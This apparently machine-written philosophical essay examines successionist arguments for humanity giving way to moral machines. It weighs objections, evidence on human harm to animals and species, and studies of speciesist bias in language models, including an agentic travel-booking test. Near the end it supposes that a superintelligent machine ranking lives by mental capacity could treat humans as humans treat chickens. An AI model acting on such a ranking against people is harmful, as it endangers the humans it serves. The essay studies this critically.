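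He stipulates that nobody should force this on existing people and that it should not involve suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, or could have artificial children instead of biological ones. He leaves open whether we are obliged to do it, and would not stop anyone from having children. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do.

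If humans were always kind to one another and to animals but still grew old and died, Dietrich would have no complaint against them, because premise 1 would be false. Shiller would still want them to make way for creatures who could live better. He does say that humans are aggressive, callous and cruel, but he lists these traits with joint pain and failing memories, as things that make our lives worse than they could be. He also remarks that we don't consider ourselves lucky to be "rash, cruel, or susceptible to cancer".

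So a reader can accept Shiller's argument while thinking well of humanity, and humans cannot answer it just by behaving better. He considers whether medicine and genetics might perfect us instead, but replies that nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, so starting from scratch will probably be easier, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space.

Dietrich and Shiller also want different things for the rest of nature. The loss of other species is one of Dietrich's main charges against us, and he wants machines that will let the rest of the world live in peace. Shiller says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth too. He thinks wild animals lead desperate and uncertain lives, and that it seems good to replace these with the best possible lives. By that standard, wiping out a species would not be terrible as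 long as something happier replaced it. Later in the paper, he grants that destroying the natural environment would lose something of value, and suggests that an artificial population might use some of the Earth's resources and return the rest to nature. Someone drawn to successionism by grief over extinctions could accept this later suggestion but should be appalled by the footnote.

Shiller acknowledges that readers may find his conclusion absurd and take the argument as a reductio, showing that one of his assumptions must be wrong. He suggests that a sceptic might deny that artificial minds are possible or recognisable, deny that we owe much to future generations, or hold that humanity has a kind of value that nothing else could replace.

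### Cohen on keeping what we have

*Rescuing conservatism* (2011), by the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, bears on this last reply. It defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. This is a view about value, not conservative politics. In a passage that Nebel (2021) quotes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Cohen says that if you happily replace a fine statue with "a merely somewhat better one", and have to destroy the original to do it, you mistreat the original by treating it as a vessel for beauty, to be thrown away when a fuller one comes along.

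In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson quotes Cohen's line that "valuable things command a certain loyalty." McPherson compares this loyalty to love. A man who loves a woman partly for her wit does not conclude, when he meets a slightly wittier woman, that she would do just as well.

Dietrich treats humanity as a vessel for intelligence. He says our level of intelligence is worth preserving but we are not, because of our moral limitations. He thinks nothing important would be lost if machines had that intelligence and went on producing art and science. Cohen would say that this confuses conserving value with conserving the things that have it. There might be as much art as before, or more, but the particular beings who made it and cared about it would be gone. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses a similar idea about our whole species, that sustaining humanity is the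 appropriate response to its value.

Cohen's bias is not absolute, however, as *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. His replacement statue is only somewhat better than the original, while Dietrich promises a vast moral improvement. The conservative can insist that such a replacement loses something valuable, but not that the loss always outweighs the gain.

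A misanthrope might also object that Cohen's conservatism may not protect humanity. Cohen excluded matters of justice from it because he did not want to conserve injustice, and Dietrich's charges against humanity include racism, rape and murder. But we can refuse to conserve an injustice and still want to conserve the people who commit it. McPherson argues that someone who appreciates what is good in the world will want reform in order to conserve it, and he quotes Edmund Burke on reformers who, "by hating vices too much", come to love people too little.

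It is less clear what a conservative about humanity wants to keep. Everyone alive today will be dead in 150 years or so, whatever happens. One of Cohen's favourite examples was All Souls College, Oxford, which has lasted for centuries although all its early fellows are dead. The conservative seems to need humanity to be like the college in this respect. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word means, suggests that people do talk about humanity as if it were a corporate entity independent of its members.

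But colleges admit new kinds of members. Dietrich calls his machines Homo sapiens 2.0, and if they are simply new members of humanity, Cohen's view gives us no reason to exclude them. Nebel challenges Cohen by imagining that All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. It would still be All Souls in name, but a conservative would want the old college back. People might feel the same about a humanity made up entirely of machines.

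Nebel doubts that every valuable thing deserves preservation. We don't try to keep sandcastles forever, or hold on to a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available. He proposes that we have reason to preserve valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, because we should care about their good. This gives us reason to protect every living person from a successor who would kill them. It gives us much less reason to preserve the species if people have fewer children, because nobody then dies early, and it's doubtful whether things can go well or badly for a species apart from its members.

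Other philosophers explain our reluctance to replace things in ways that a successionist could partly accept. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that someone who judges actions only by their results can count a thing's history as part of its value. On this view, a statue that has stood in a square for four hundred years can have value that a new one would lack. This gives machine successors a strong reason to preserve our paintings and cathedrals, but a weaker reason to want more humans to exist.

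In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) starts from the fact that people become attached to the things in their lives and find it painful to lose them. This is a particular problem for Shiller, because his principle applies only when we would sacrifice comparatively little. Shiller suggests that the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial children. Some might be content with that, but others would have badly wanted grandchildren, and their grief would count as part of the sacrifice even on his terms.

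Premise 3 is therefore harder to defend than Dietrich suggests. He has to show both that machines could produce art and science and that the gain would be large enough to justify giving up the beings who produce them now.

### From a bad record to replacement

Premise 5 makes two recommendations, to build the machines and to withdraw, and the first doesn't imply the second. When a better doctor arrives in a village, perhaps the old one should stop seeing patients, but nobody expects her to leave. Dietrich says that once the machines exist, our continued existence will be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental". Pointlessness alone would be no reason to end it, since people don't exist to fill a role. So his case for withdrawal has to rest on the harm that humans would go on doing.

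One objection is that guilt does not pass from individuals to their species or their children. A girl born tomorrow has enslaved nobody and driven no species to extinction. We don't imprison a thief's daughter for the theft, and it seems no fairer to say that humanity, including this girl, has forfeited the future because of what others did before she was born.

The best reply is that withdrawal is a precaution, not a punishment. A port doctor can quarantine a passenger who carries a disease but has done nothing wrong. Premise 2 supports this reply, because people are less to blame for dispositions they inherited and cannot remove. So although Dietrich writes that "moral corruption infests our being", his argument depends on humans being dangerous, not on anyone being wicked.

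But a precaution has to be proportionate to the danger. Quarantine lasts a few weeks, and the doctor needs evidence about the passenger or her ship. Dietrich himself says that most people are far from bad, and that his concern is a capacity for badness that belongs to being human. He also expects some of the machines to turn out bad, and he proposes dealing with those machines rather than ending the whole population. He must therefore explain why humanity cannot deal with its own offenders in the same way. He could say that far fewer machines would offend, and that might be true, but his case for our extinction would then depend on an estimate of how often machines that don't exist would offend.

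Another objection is that reform or restraint may be enough to deal with the harm. Restraint doesn't require people to become better. Many drivers leave the car at home when they drink because they fear losing their licence, even if they like drinking as much as ever. Fishing quotas can save a species even if fishermen don't care about it. Dietrich says most about education, which is only one way to change what people do. He warns that effective teaching might require draconian measures, but almost any such measure would be less draconian than ending the human race.

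A successionist can reply that every generation would need police and quotas to restrain it, whereas humans would need to withdraw only once. A single failure of restraint, such as a nuclear war, could undo centuries of success. This is the strongest reply, and it is especially persuasive if the worst harms are both likely and irreversible. But humans could not reverse their withdrawal if the machines turned out worse than hoped, whereas they could still consider replacement if reform failed.

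Waiting lets more species die out, but replacing humans may not save them either. Dietrich thought in 2011 that machines as intelligent as humans were many decades away, if not centuries, and a peaceful withdrawal would take several generations more. On the estimates he uses, half of all species could be gone by then. Better machines might arrive sooner than he expected, which would weaken this point, but saving the species now in danger would still require people to change their behaviour long before the last human dies.

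The machines would also make restraint easier. If they are as good and clever as Dietrich says, they could help humans settle disputes, protect children and grow food on less land. He believes they would not kill us, so he must think they could live alongside us for a while. Shiller goes further and says that keeping a token number of humans in small communities would be consistent with the spirit of his proposal. A smaller humanity supervised by machines might do very little harm. Someone who still wanted it to disappear would need a reason other than premise 1. Shiller has one, since he thinks the resources would do more good elsewhere. Dietrich might say that people under permanent supervision are not worth preserving, though many of those people would probably disagree.

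The remaining objection is that the people to be replaced have not consented. Dietrich writes that "we" should exit, as though humanity could decide as one, but in practice some people would decide for everyone else. A contributor to *Unpicking Extinction*, an online discussion, finds it hard to think of anyone who would murder him as a worthy successor, but does not object to humanity gradually changing into something else.

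Shiller's proviso against force is the best reply. If people have fewer children because they want to, nobody loses anything without agreeing to it, and people who are never conceived cannot complain. Shiller could add that no generation asks the next for permission before deciding what kind of world to leave it. This answers the objection for people who freely choose not to have children, but not for those who have children in a society that is planning for the end of humanity. Their children grow up among fewer and fewer people, with machines using more and more of the land.

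The proviso also makes extinction very unlikely. Some people will always want children, and Shiller would not stop them. The people who gave up having children for the sake of the future would tend to be those who take moral arguments seriously, and the next generation would come from everyone else. If conscience runs in families at all, through genes or upbringing, their choice would leave a smaller population with less conscience. Dietrich has particular reason to worry about this because he thinks our moral failings are largely inherited.

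## Whether the record supports the charge

Dietrich claims that people do vast harm and that nobody can teach them to stop. The harm is easy to document, though he barely mentions the largest part of it. For the second claim, he relies mainly on evolutionary accounts of child abuse, racism and rape, and other researchers dispute those accounts.

### The harm in figures

The largest numbers are for the animals that people eat. Using United Nations data, Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates, reports in *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* that about 87.9 billion land animals were slaughtered in 2024, nearly eleven for every person alive. Most were chickens, and there were more ducks than pigs, sheep and cows combined. The total grew by 1.85% in a year, about twice as fast as the human population.

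Fish are harder to count because governments record catches by weight. Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, converted tonnes to individuals using estimated weights for each kind of fish, and estimated that between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish were caught a year from 2000 to 2019. For farmed fish in 2019, Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* gives two estimates, 77 billion and 124 billion. The higher one comes from Mood, Lara, Boyland and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, and leaves out fish that die before slaughter. In Norway, about 15% of farmed salmon at sea died each year in the late 2010s.

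How the animals live also matters. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) reports an estimate that 74% of the world's land livestock live on factory farms, where farmers confine large numbers of animals in cramped conditions. With farmed fish included, the share is 94%. Both figures are rough because they draw on another institute's poorly documented assumptions, and the second also assumes that most fish farming is intensive. The 74% describes animals alive at any one time. The share of land animals farmed over a whole year is probably higher, because chickens are the land animals most likely to live on factory farms and farmers slaughter most of them within two months.

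People kill one another on a far smaller scale, although the scale has been growing. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), which summarises the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's latest count, reports that organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. The programme recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since its records begin in 1946. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gives 187,000 deaths for 2024. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) uses the same programme's data but puts the 2025 total above 255,000, so the exact number is uncertain. Both *UCDP* and *Conflict trends* report that killings of civilians in one-sided attacks rose from 14,200 in 2024 to about 76,500 in 2025, mainly because of the massacre in the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

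The standard source on other species is the Red List, maintained by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reports that 48,646 of the 172,620 species on the list, or 28%, are at risk of extinction. Specialists have assessed every known bird species and found that 61% have shrinking populations, up from 44% in 2016. The main cause is habitat loss from farming and logging.

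These figures support the charge of vast harm, but some are better evidence than others against humanity as a whole. Cooper's test for misanthropy requires that a failing turn up almost everywhere people live, and war does not easily meet it. The conflicts of 2025 took place in 35 countries and killed about three in every 100,000 people worldwide. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone accounted for about 62% of deaths in battle. A defender of humanity can put most of the blame on particular governments and armed groups.

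Blame for the treatment of farm animals is much harder to confine to a few people or countries. Belarus and Guyana slaughter the most land animals per person, so rich countries are not the only ones responsible. Some countries export much of their meat, however, so these figures don't show who eats it. Farmers produce what most people buy, so a defender of humanity can't just blame a few cruel farmers.

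Most people nevertheless say they disapprove. Our World in Data's *Most people care about farm animals* (2026) describes a survey of British adults in which fewer than 13% found any of the listed farming practices acceptable. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* reports similar results from the United States, where 85% of respondents called battery cages for hens unacceptable and 84% said the same of narrow crates for pregnant pigs. Only 16% approved of the most accepted practice, killing pigs in gas chambers.

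A misanthrope could use these surveys to make the charge more serious, because someone who thinks a practice is wrong and pays for it anyway has less excuse than someone who sees nothing wrong with it. But people can disapprove in a survey without giving anything up, and some respondents may not have known that the practices were standard until a researcher asked about them. The surveys are evidence against the idea that people feel nothing for farm animals. They suggest an ordinary weakness, in which people dislike a practice but not enough to change what they eat.

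### The extinction forecast

In 2007, Dietrich cited a forecast that up to a fifth of all species could die out within 30 years. That period ends in 2037, and almost two-thirds of it has passed.

Recorded extinctions are far below the forecast. The World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) reported that the Red List had logged 873 extinctions since 1500 among almost 106,000 species assessed, or less than 1% in five centuries. The October 2025 update added only a handful more. For a fifth of the species now on the list to disappear by 2037, about 70% of those at risk would have to die out. Among birds, the forecast would fail even if every species at risk disappeared, because only about one in nine is at risk.

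The official record does lag behind actual extinctions. The IUCN listed the slender-billed curlew as extinct in 2025, though it was last recorded in 1995. A relative of the ebony tree was listed as extinct more than 170 years after its last record. Most species are not on the IUCN's list at all, and an unnamed insect can vanish unnoticed. So the true number of extinctions is certainly higher than the recorded number. But at the forecast rate, about an eighth of all species would have disappeared since 2007, and people who watch birds and mammals would surely have noticed losses on that scale.

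Dietrich can say that he wrote "up to" and "could", that the deadline hasn't passed, and that the charge doesn't depend on the date. If people are driving more than a quarter of assessed species towards extinction, it is not much of a defence that the species are dying out more slowly than he expected. But the slower pace does affect what we should do, because species that are still alive can recover, and an argument for replacing humanity is weaker when there is more time to try something else.

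Some species have recovered because people protected them, though these recoveries are small compared with the losses. Green turtles have moved from Endangered to Least Concern, and their numbers have grown by about 28% since the 1970s, but they remain far scarcer than before European colonisation. Conservationists guarded nesting beaches, persuaded communities to take fewer eggs, and promoted devices that let turtles escape from fishing nets. The Rodrigues warbler, a small bird from an Indian Ocean island, was Critically Endangered in 1996 and is now Least Concern because people restored the forest where it lives.

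### Stepfathers, outsiders and rape

As his first piece of evidence that human faults are fixed, Dietrich says that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed. He takes this from the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who wrote *Homicide* (1988). From American data for 1976, they calculated that a child living with a step-parent or other substitute parent was about 100 times as likely to die from abuse as a child living only with natural parents. To explain this, they argued that natural selection favours parents who care most for their own offspring, so a stepfather will tend to have less affection to restrain him when a baby has been screaming all night.

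Dietrich compares stepfathers to langurs. When a male of this monkey species takes over a troop, he kills the previous male's infants and mates with their mothers. The comparison suggests that men have evolved an urge to kill stepchildren, but Daly and Wilson did not claim this. They thought that men who kill their stepchildren lack the love that protects most children. Killing infants helps a male langur father offspring, but a man who kills his stepchild is more likely to go to prison than to father more children.

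Hans Temrin and two colleagues later studied child homicides in Sweden from 1975 to 1995. They reported in 2000 that children living with a step-parent were at no greater risk than children living with two genetic parents. Daly and Wilson replied that stepchildren are older on average, while victims of fatal abuse are mostly very young. When they allowed for age, they found a higher risk to young stepchildren in Sweden as well.

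Daly and Wilson had estimated that the risk to young children in Britain from stepfathers was over 100 times the risk from genetic fathers. In 2019, Gavin Nobes and colleagues re-examined the evidence with updated homicide records and better population figures, and put it at about 16 times. Stepfathers also tend to be younger than genetic fathers, and young men are more violent. After the team controlled for the father's age, the risk from stepfathers who lived with the mother was about six times the risk from genetic fathers. Above the age of four, stepchildren were at no greater risk than other children.

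A sixfold difference is still large, and evolution may explain some of it. But the British results also show that some of the apparent effect of lacking a genetic tie came from stepfathers being younger than fathers, and that part of the risk should fall as they age. Relative risks can also make a rare crime sound normal. Even on Daly and Wilson's higher figures, stepfathers killed well under one in a thousand young stepchildren in any year. This is poor evidence for the fault Dietrich says he is describing in ordinary people.

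Dietrich argues that racism arose because groups of early humans competed, and selection between groups favoured people who cooperated with their own side and disliked outsiders. Biologists disagree about how important selection between groups was in human evolution. But even on Dietrich's account, historical accident determines which groups a person hates. If so, people inherit a readiness to take sides rather than racism itself. Catholics and Protestants in most of Europe no longer kill one another, though their ancestors did so for generations and the readiness to take sides is presumably still there.

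Dietrich's discussion of rape relies on Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer's book *A Natural History of Rape* (2000). He writes that most victims are between 16 and 22, close to the most fertile years, and that most rapists are young men at the height of their sexual motivation. He also writes that few victims suffer severe, lasting physical injuries, which he thinks makes sense if rape evolved as a way of fathering children. He adds that rape occurs in every human society and in many other animals. He concludes that it is either an adaptation, which evolved because it helped men to reproduce, or a by-product of other adaptations for mating.

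The book's critics, among them the biologist Jerry Coyne, disputed the evidence about victims' ages. In a large American survey published in 1992, 29% of the rapes that women reported happened before they were eleven, when they were too young to conceive. Men also rape other men. Neither fact fits well with the idea that rape evolved to produce children. Both are compatible with the by-product theory. If that theory means only that men would not rape without evolved sexual desires, it is almost certainly true, but it doesn't explain why some men rape and most do not.

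Thornhill favoured the theory that rape is an adaptation, and Palmer the theory that it is a by-product. Both thought it could be reduced, and they proposed teaching young men about the evolutionary origins of their sexual impulses so that they could control them. Yet Dietrich used their work as evidence that education can't remove the fault. Thornhill and Palmer may have been too optimistic, but they didn't think an evolutionary explanation meant education couldn't help.

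The harms that Dietrich tries to explain are also not the ones that make up most of the charge. Even if evolution had fixed child abuse, racism and rape in us, this would not show that it had fixed factory farming. Nobody kept chickens by the tens of thousands in sheds until the twentieth century. The indifference behind factory farming may be ancient, but people with the same indifference lived without factory farms for thousands of years.

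### Evolved but not unalterable

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A fondness for sugar, for example, probably evolved when sweet food was scarce and valuable, but people with the same fondness eat very different amounts of sugar depending on what the shops sell, what it costs and whether they worry about their teeth. When Dietrich says that bad behaviour is part of the human blueprint, he may be right that people have the disposition but wrong about how often they will act on it.

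The history of homicide is some of the best evidence for this. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), the criminologist Manuel Eisner collected estimates from coroners' rolls, court records and, for later periods, national statistics. The estimates for England fall from more than 20 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about one in the twentieth. Other parts of western Europe saw similar declines, but at different times, and Italy's rate was still high long after England's had fallen.

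The medieval figures are uncertain, since historians often guess how many people lived in a town. Modern surgeons also save many victims who would once have died, so the number of attacks has fallen less than the number of deaths. But most of the English decline came before antibiotics or blood transfusions. Scholars disagree about whether stronger courts, changing ideas of honour or a general growth in self-control did most to cause it. Evolution is very unlikely to have made Englishmen twenty times less murderous in about twenty-five generations.

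Slavery is Dietrich's own example of how incomplete moral progress can be. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that about 50 million people were in forced labour or forced marriage in 2021. But the law and public opinion have turned slavery from a respectable trade into a crime that people must hide, so the slavery that remains doesn't show that further progress is impossible.

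He has a better reply in the conflict figures. Uppsala University counted two conflicts between states in 2023 and eight in 2025. If circumstances can make people less violent without changing their dispositions, circumstances can also quickly make them more violent. The fall in English homicide did not prevent the two world wars. So the record doesn't support a belief in steady moral progress. It better supports the view that violence may never go away, but that societies can live with it for decades if they maintain the conditions that restrain it. Whether this is good enough depends on how much damage would be done if those restraints failed.

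The treatment of animals is harder to reconcile with a belief in progress, because the number of animals people slaughter has grown for decades and is still growing faster than the population. This is partly because people have become richer and can afford more meat. The same prosperity that saved a great many children from hunger has also put tens of billions of chickens in sheds. Humans may have become less cruel to one another during the century in which they did the most harm to animals.

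Still, this practice is new and most people say they dislike it, so it would be strange to call it incurable. A shopper who gives up cheap eggs on her own makes almost no difference while everyone else goes on eating them. If a government bans the cages, everyone pays more and the hens benefit. The large majorities in the British and American surveys suggest that such laws could win support, though people may be less keen when egg prices rise. Nobody knows how far this kind of reform can go, and Dietrich's evidence about stepfathers and rape doesn't help to settle it.

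### Whether people judge humanity too harshly

People who think humanity is getting worse may be mistaken. *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), by Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert, examined decades of surveys and found that people in at least 60 countries believed morality was declining. Americans had been saying so for at least 70 years. If they had been right, people's reports of how others treated them should have become worse over that period. Yet there was hardly any change in how people answered questions about the present, such as whether they had been treated with respect the day before or had recently helped a stranger.

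Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the illusion has two causes. People notice and hear about bad behaviour more than good, which makes the present look bad. Bad memories also tend to lose their emotional force faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. If this is correct, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know well, because they then rely less on the news, and when they judge times before they were born, which they can't remember. They tested both predictions and found support for them.

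The study's method could miss a real moral decline, because people whose standards fell along with their behaviour might go on giving the same answers. This is less of a worry for a question about whether someone gave to charity last month than for one about whether people are "good". The study also concerns a trend, so it bears mainly on the people Kidd calls retrospective misanthropes, who compare humanity with a lost age of innocence. Dietrich is not one of them, since he thinks people were always bad and have become slightly better.

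Experiments with lost wallets test what people now expect of strangers. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues sent research assistants into banks, hotels, museums, post offices and other public places in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistants handed more than 17,000 wallets to employees at the counter, said they had found them in the street, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address, and most contained a key. Some held no money, and others the local equivalent of $13.45.

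Employees emailed the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets containing $94.15, and the rate rose to 72%. Neither professional economists nor members of the public had predicted that more money would make people more honest. The researchers suggest that keeping a larger sum makes people feel more like thieves, and that they give up the money to avoid that feeling.

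The *World Happiness Report 2025* finds that lost wallets are returned about twice as often as people expect. This comparison is loose because a receptionist with a manager nearby may behave better than a passer-by with nobody watching. On the other hand, an employee who put the wallet in a drawer and waited for its owner would count as not having returned it. A misanthrope can also point out that nobody emailed about roughly half the wallets containing $13.45. But most people expected even fewer returns, so their low opinion of strangers was at least partly mistaken.

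None of this shows that people are wrong about how humanity treats animals. A receptionist in Warsaw can go to some trouble to return a stranger's wallet and then eat a chicken sandwich from a factory farm for lunch. Someone who expects her to steal the money is too hard on her, but her honesty doesn't affect Cooper's complaint about animals, because the chicken still had a miserable life. People might even be too hard on humanity about honesty and too easy on it about animals. They see strangers' dishonesty in the news every day, but few of them ever see inside a factory farm, and they have an interest in not thinking about what happens there.

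Somebody who wants machines to take over because "people are awful" is often thinking of how people treat one another, and the evidence from the wallet experiments suggests that this disgust goes too far. A misanthrope who has spent years studying farms and extinctions objects to how humans treat other species, and can accept every result about wallets without giving up that complaint.

### Whether harms and goods can be added up

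Dietrich writes that human goodness "is more than balanced by human depravity", but he doesn't explain how he compared the two, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

Suppose that killing a chicken or any other farmed land animal is a thousandth as bad as killing a person. A year's slaughter would then be as bad as killing about 88 million people, or some 360 times as bad as all the deaths in organised violence in 2025. If it is a billionth as bad, the slaughter would be equivalent to 88 murders, which is fewer than many cities have in a year. The verdict therefore depends on a number that people have chosen very differently. Fish make the problem worse, because there are so many of them and their experience is even harder to imagine. This calculation also compares only one kind of killing with another, and a full judgement of humanity would have to weigh the killing of animals against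 human achievements such as music.

It is also unclear what to compare the harms with. Most of the wild fish that people catch would otherwise have died in some other way, often eaten by other fish, and most farmed chickens would never have existed without farming. The number of deaths is therefore a poor measure of the harm, though this doesn't excuse the farms if the chickens' lives are worse than no life at all. Counting the benefits also requires deciding whether a vaccine is a good deed by humanity or just humans looking after themselves.

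Even if these problems had answers, a benefit to one being would not make up for a harm to another. A surgeon who saves a thousand patients and murders one is still a murderer. The thousand have every reason to be grateful to him, but that does not make up for the death of the one he killed. Likewise, our music does not make up for the harm we do to chickens, because the chickens don't get to enjoy it. John Rawls made a related objection to utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce. He thought they treated separate people as if they were parts of a single person, who can reasonably accept pain now for pleasure later.

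A utilitarian would reply that we have to add up benefits and harms across people all the time. A health minister with a fixed budget can't fund every drug, and she would be foolish not to compare the patients each would help. This is a good reply, but the minister is choosing between policies, not judging anyone's character. Svoboda's verdict that humanity is morally bad may therefore not depend on such a sum, just as a jury can convict the surgeon without counting the patients he saved.

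Dietrich can also drop the claim about balance from his first premise, since vast harm is a reason to act however much good accompanies it. But he still needs some comparisons, because he recommends that humans withdraw, which would end whatever good they do along with the harm. Some comparisons are much easier than others. Nearly everyone can agree that humanity would be better without factory farms, and they can see this without weighing animal suffering against human achievements. To show that no humanity would be better than humanity with or without factory farms, Dietrich would need most of the numbers that nobody has.

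## Whether machines made by humans would be better

Even if Dietrich could measure exactly how much harm humans do, he would still need to know how machines would behave. He expects them to behave well because they "would lack an evolutionary past like ours", and so would lack the urges he blames for rape and racism. Shiller simply assumes that engineers can leave out our vices. He writes that these are "not the inevitable vices of any intelligent being", and that our creations could be deeply caring, loyal, wise and good-humoured.

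Dietrich pictured engineers who would work out how the human mind works and then build a new one without the worst parts. This may well be possible, but the engineers behind today's leading AI systems use a different method, which passes human traits on to the machines.

### What a language model inherits

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of which people wrote. Training improves the predictions by adjusting billions of numbers inside the model. Engineers don't choose these numbers and can't easily interpret them. The company then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its replies. The model therefore picks up patterns first from what people have written and then from what they approve of.

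A language model has never had a stepchild or a rival, but it is trained on text written by people, many of whom had both, and the text contains their jealousy and prejudices. It also contains the memoirs of escaped slaves and the speeches of abolitionists. Today's chatbots readily condemn slavery, as Dietrich expected moral machines to, but they can do so because people argued about it for centuries and wrote the arguments down.

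Training for human approval removes some of the worst material, but only what the people in charge consider bad. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) warned that language models would reproduce the euphemisms and stereotypes that people use about animals. According to *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024), training for approval did not solve this problem, because companies tune their models to avoid content that harms humans but not content that harms other animals.

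Machines' lack of an evolutionary past doesn't guarantee that they will behave well. They could still turn out better than us if they inherit more of our conscience than of our cruelty.

### Good advice

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

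For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch recruited academics and clergy as well as business students and members of the public, because ordinary readers might miss mistakes that a specialist would notice. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate so that its style would not reveal which reply was its own. They also chose dilemmas published after the model's release, so it could not have learned his answers. When people compared GPT-4's reply with Appiah's without knowing who wrote each, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only eleven of them made this comparison.

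In a second experiment, 72.6% of the participants who had seen only the dilemmas said they would prefer advice from a human expert. Among those who read both replies without knowing the source, 46.3% preferred the human's. So people may underestimate machines, much as they underestimated strangers who find wallets.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that human faults must make a machine's moral judgement worse than ours. But they are weak evidence of how a machine would behave. A man who hasn't spoken to his own brother for ten years can write a wise letter to a stranger about forgiving her brother, because he has no grudge against her brother and gives up nothing by writing it.

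Companies also train models to produce replies that people like, so it is unsurprising that people like them. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the difference to GPT-4's writing style. Meincke and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by making GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but they still measured only how useful people found the advice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that we should treat such tests with some skepticism.

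A rater is also unlikely to notice a moral fault that he shares with the machine. If he sees nothing wrong with battery cages, it will seem sensible to him when the machine suggests an egg dish for a dinner party without mentioning how the hens were kept.

### Bullfights and buffalo-hide boots

The treatment of animals is a good test of whether AI successors would be better than humans, because so much of the case against humanity concerns it. A successor that treated animals as we do would be no better than us in the respect that matters most to Cooper.

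In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues gave 17 language models about a thousand remarks, such as one from somebody pleased with a durable pair of buffalo-hide boots. On average, the models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating against animals because of their species) but only 34% as morally wrong. The second figure is not obviously too low, since many readers will see nothing wrong with the boots either. But the models closely followed Western custom in their judgements, condemning 49% of the remarks about fur and 28% of those about meat.

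The researchers also asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, the models objected or refused 95% of the time. When it was a pig, cow or chicken, they continued in a neutral or approving way 59% of the time. These responses seem to follow Western eating habits, since a pig is not obviously less able to suffer than a dog.

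In other tests, some models seemed less prejudiced than people. On a standard questionnaire, most expressed weaker speciesist attitudes than American adults, although the questionnaire may have been in their training text. When a chimpanzee and a human had equal mental capacities and only one could have a life-saving medicine, the models had no preference. When the chimpanzee had greater mental capacities, five of the seven models chose the chimpanzee. But when choosing between boats carrying people and boats carrying dogs or pigs, the models nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred animals, and favoured humans more strongly than adults or children did. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that in dilemmas about driverless cars, most GPT-4o models also favoured humans over pets more strongly than people do.

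Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give weight to mental capacity rather than species. A successionist may think this fairer than favoring one's own species. But a superintelligent machine that ranked lives by mental capacity would rank its own above ours, and might then treat us as we treat chickens. It would also still rank chickens near the bottom.

All of these tests measure what models write. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do by giving ten of them the job of a travel agent, with tools for finding and buying tickets in a simulated catalogue. A customer might ask for an authentic local spectacle in Seville without mentioning animals, and the agent could book a bullfight or a flamenco show. An agent that booked at random would avoid options that exploit animals 65% of the time on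 average, and none of the ten models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 avoided them 19% of the time.

But the researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the customer's request, and an obliging human travel agent would probably book the bullfight too. The low scores may reflect a tendency to give customers what they ask for rather than indifference to the bulls. This is only a partial defence, because farmers who keep hens in cages are also meeting customer demand.

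The models did much better in some situations than others. They avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid an activity more often when its effects on animals got more attention in searches, news reports and Wikipedia. With only thirteen scenarios, this pattern could easily be weaker than it looks. But we would expect it if models learn to avoid the cruelties that people already complain about, in which case a model trained on the writings of 1750 might not have condemned slavery so quickly.

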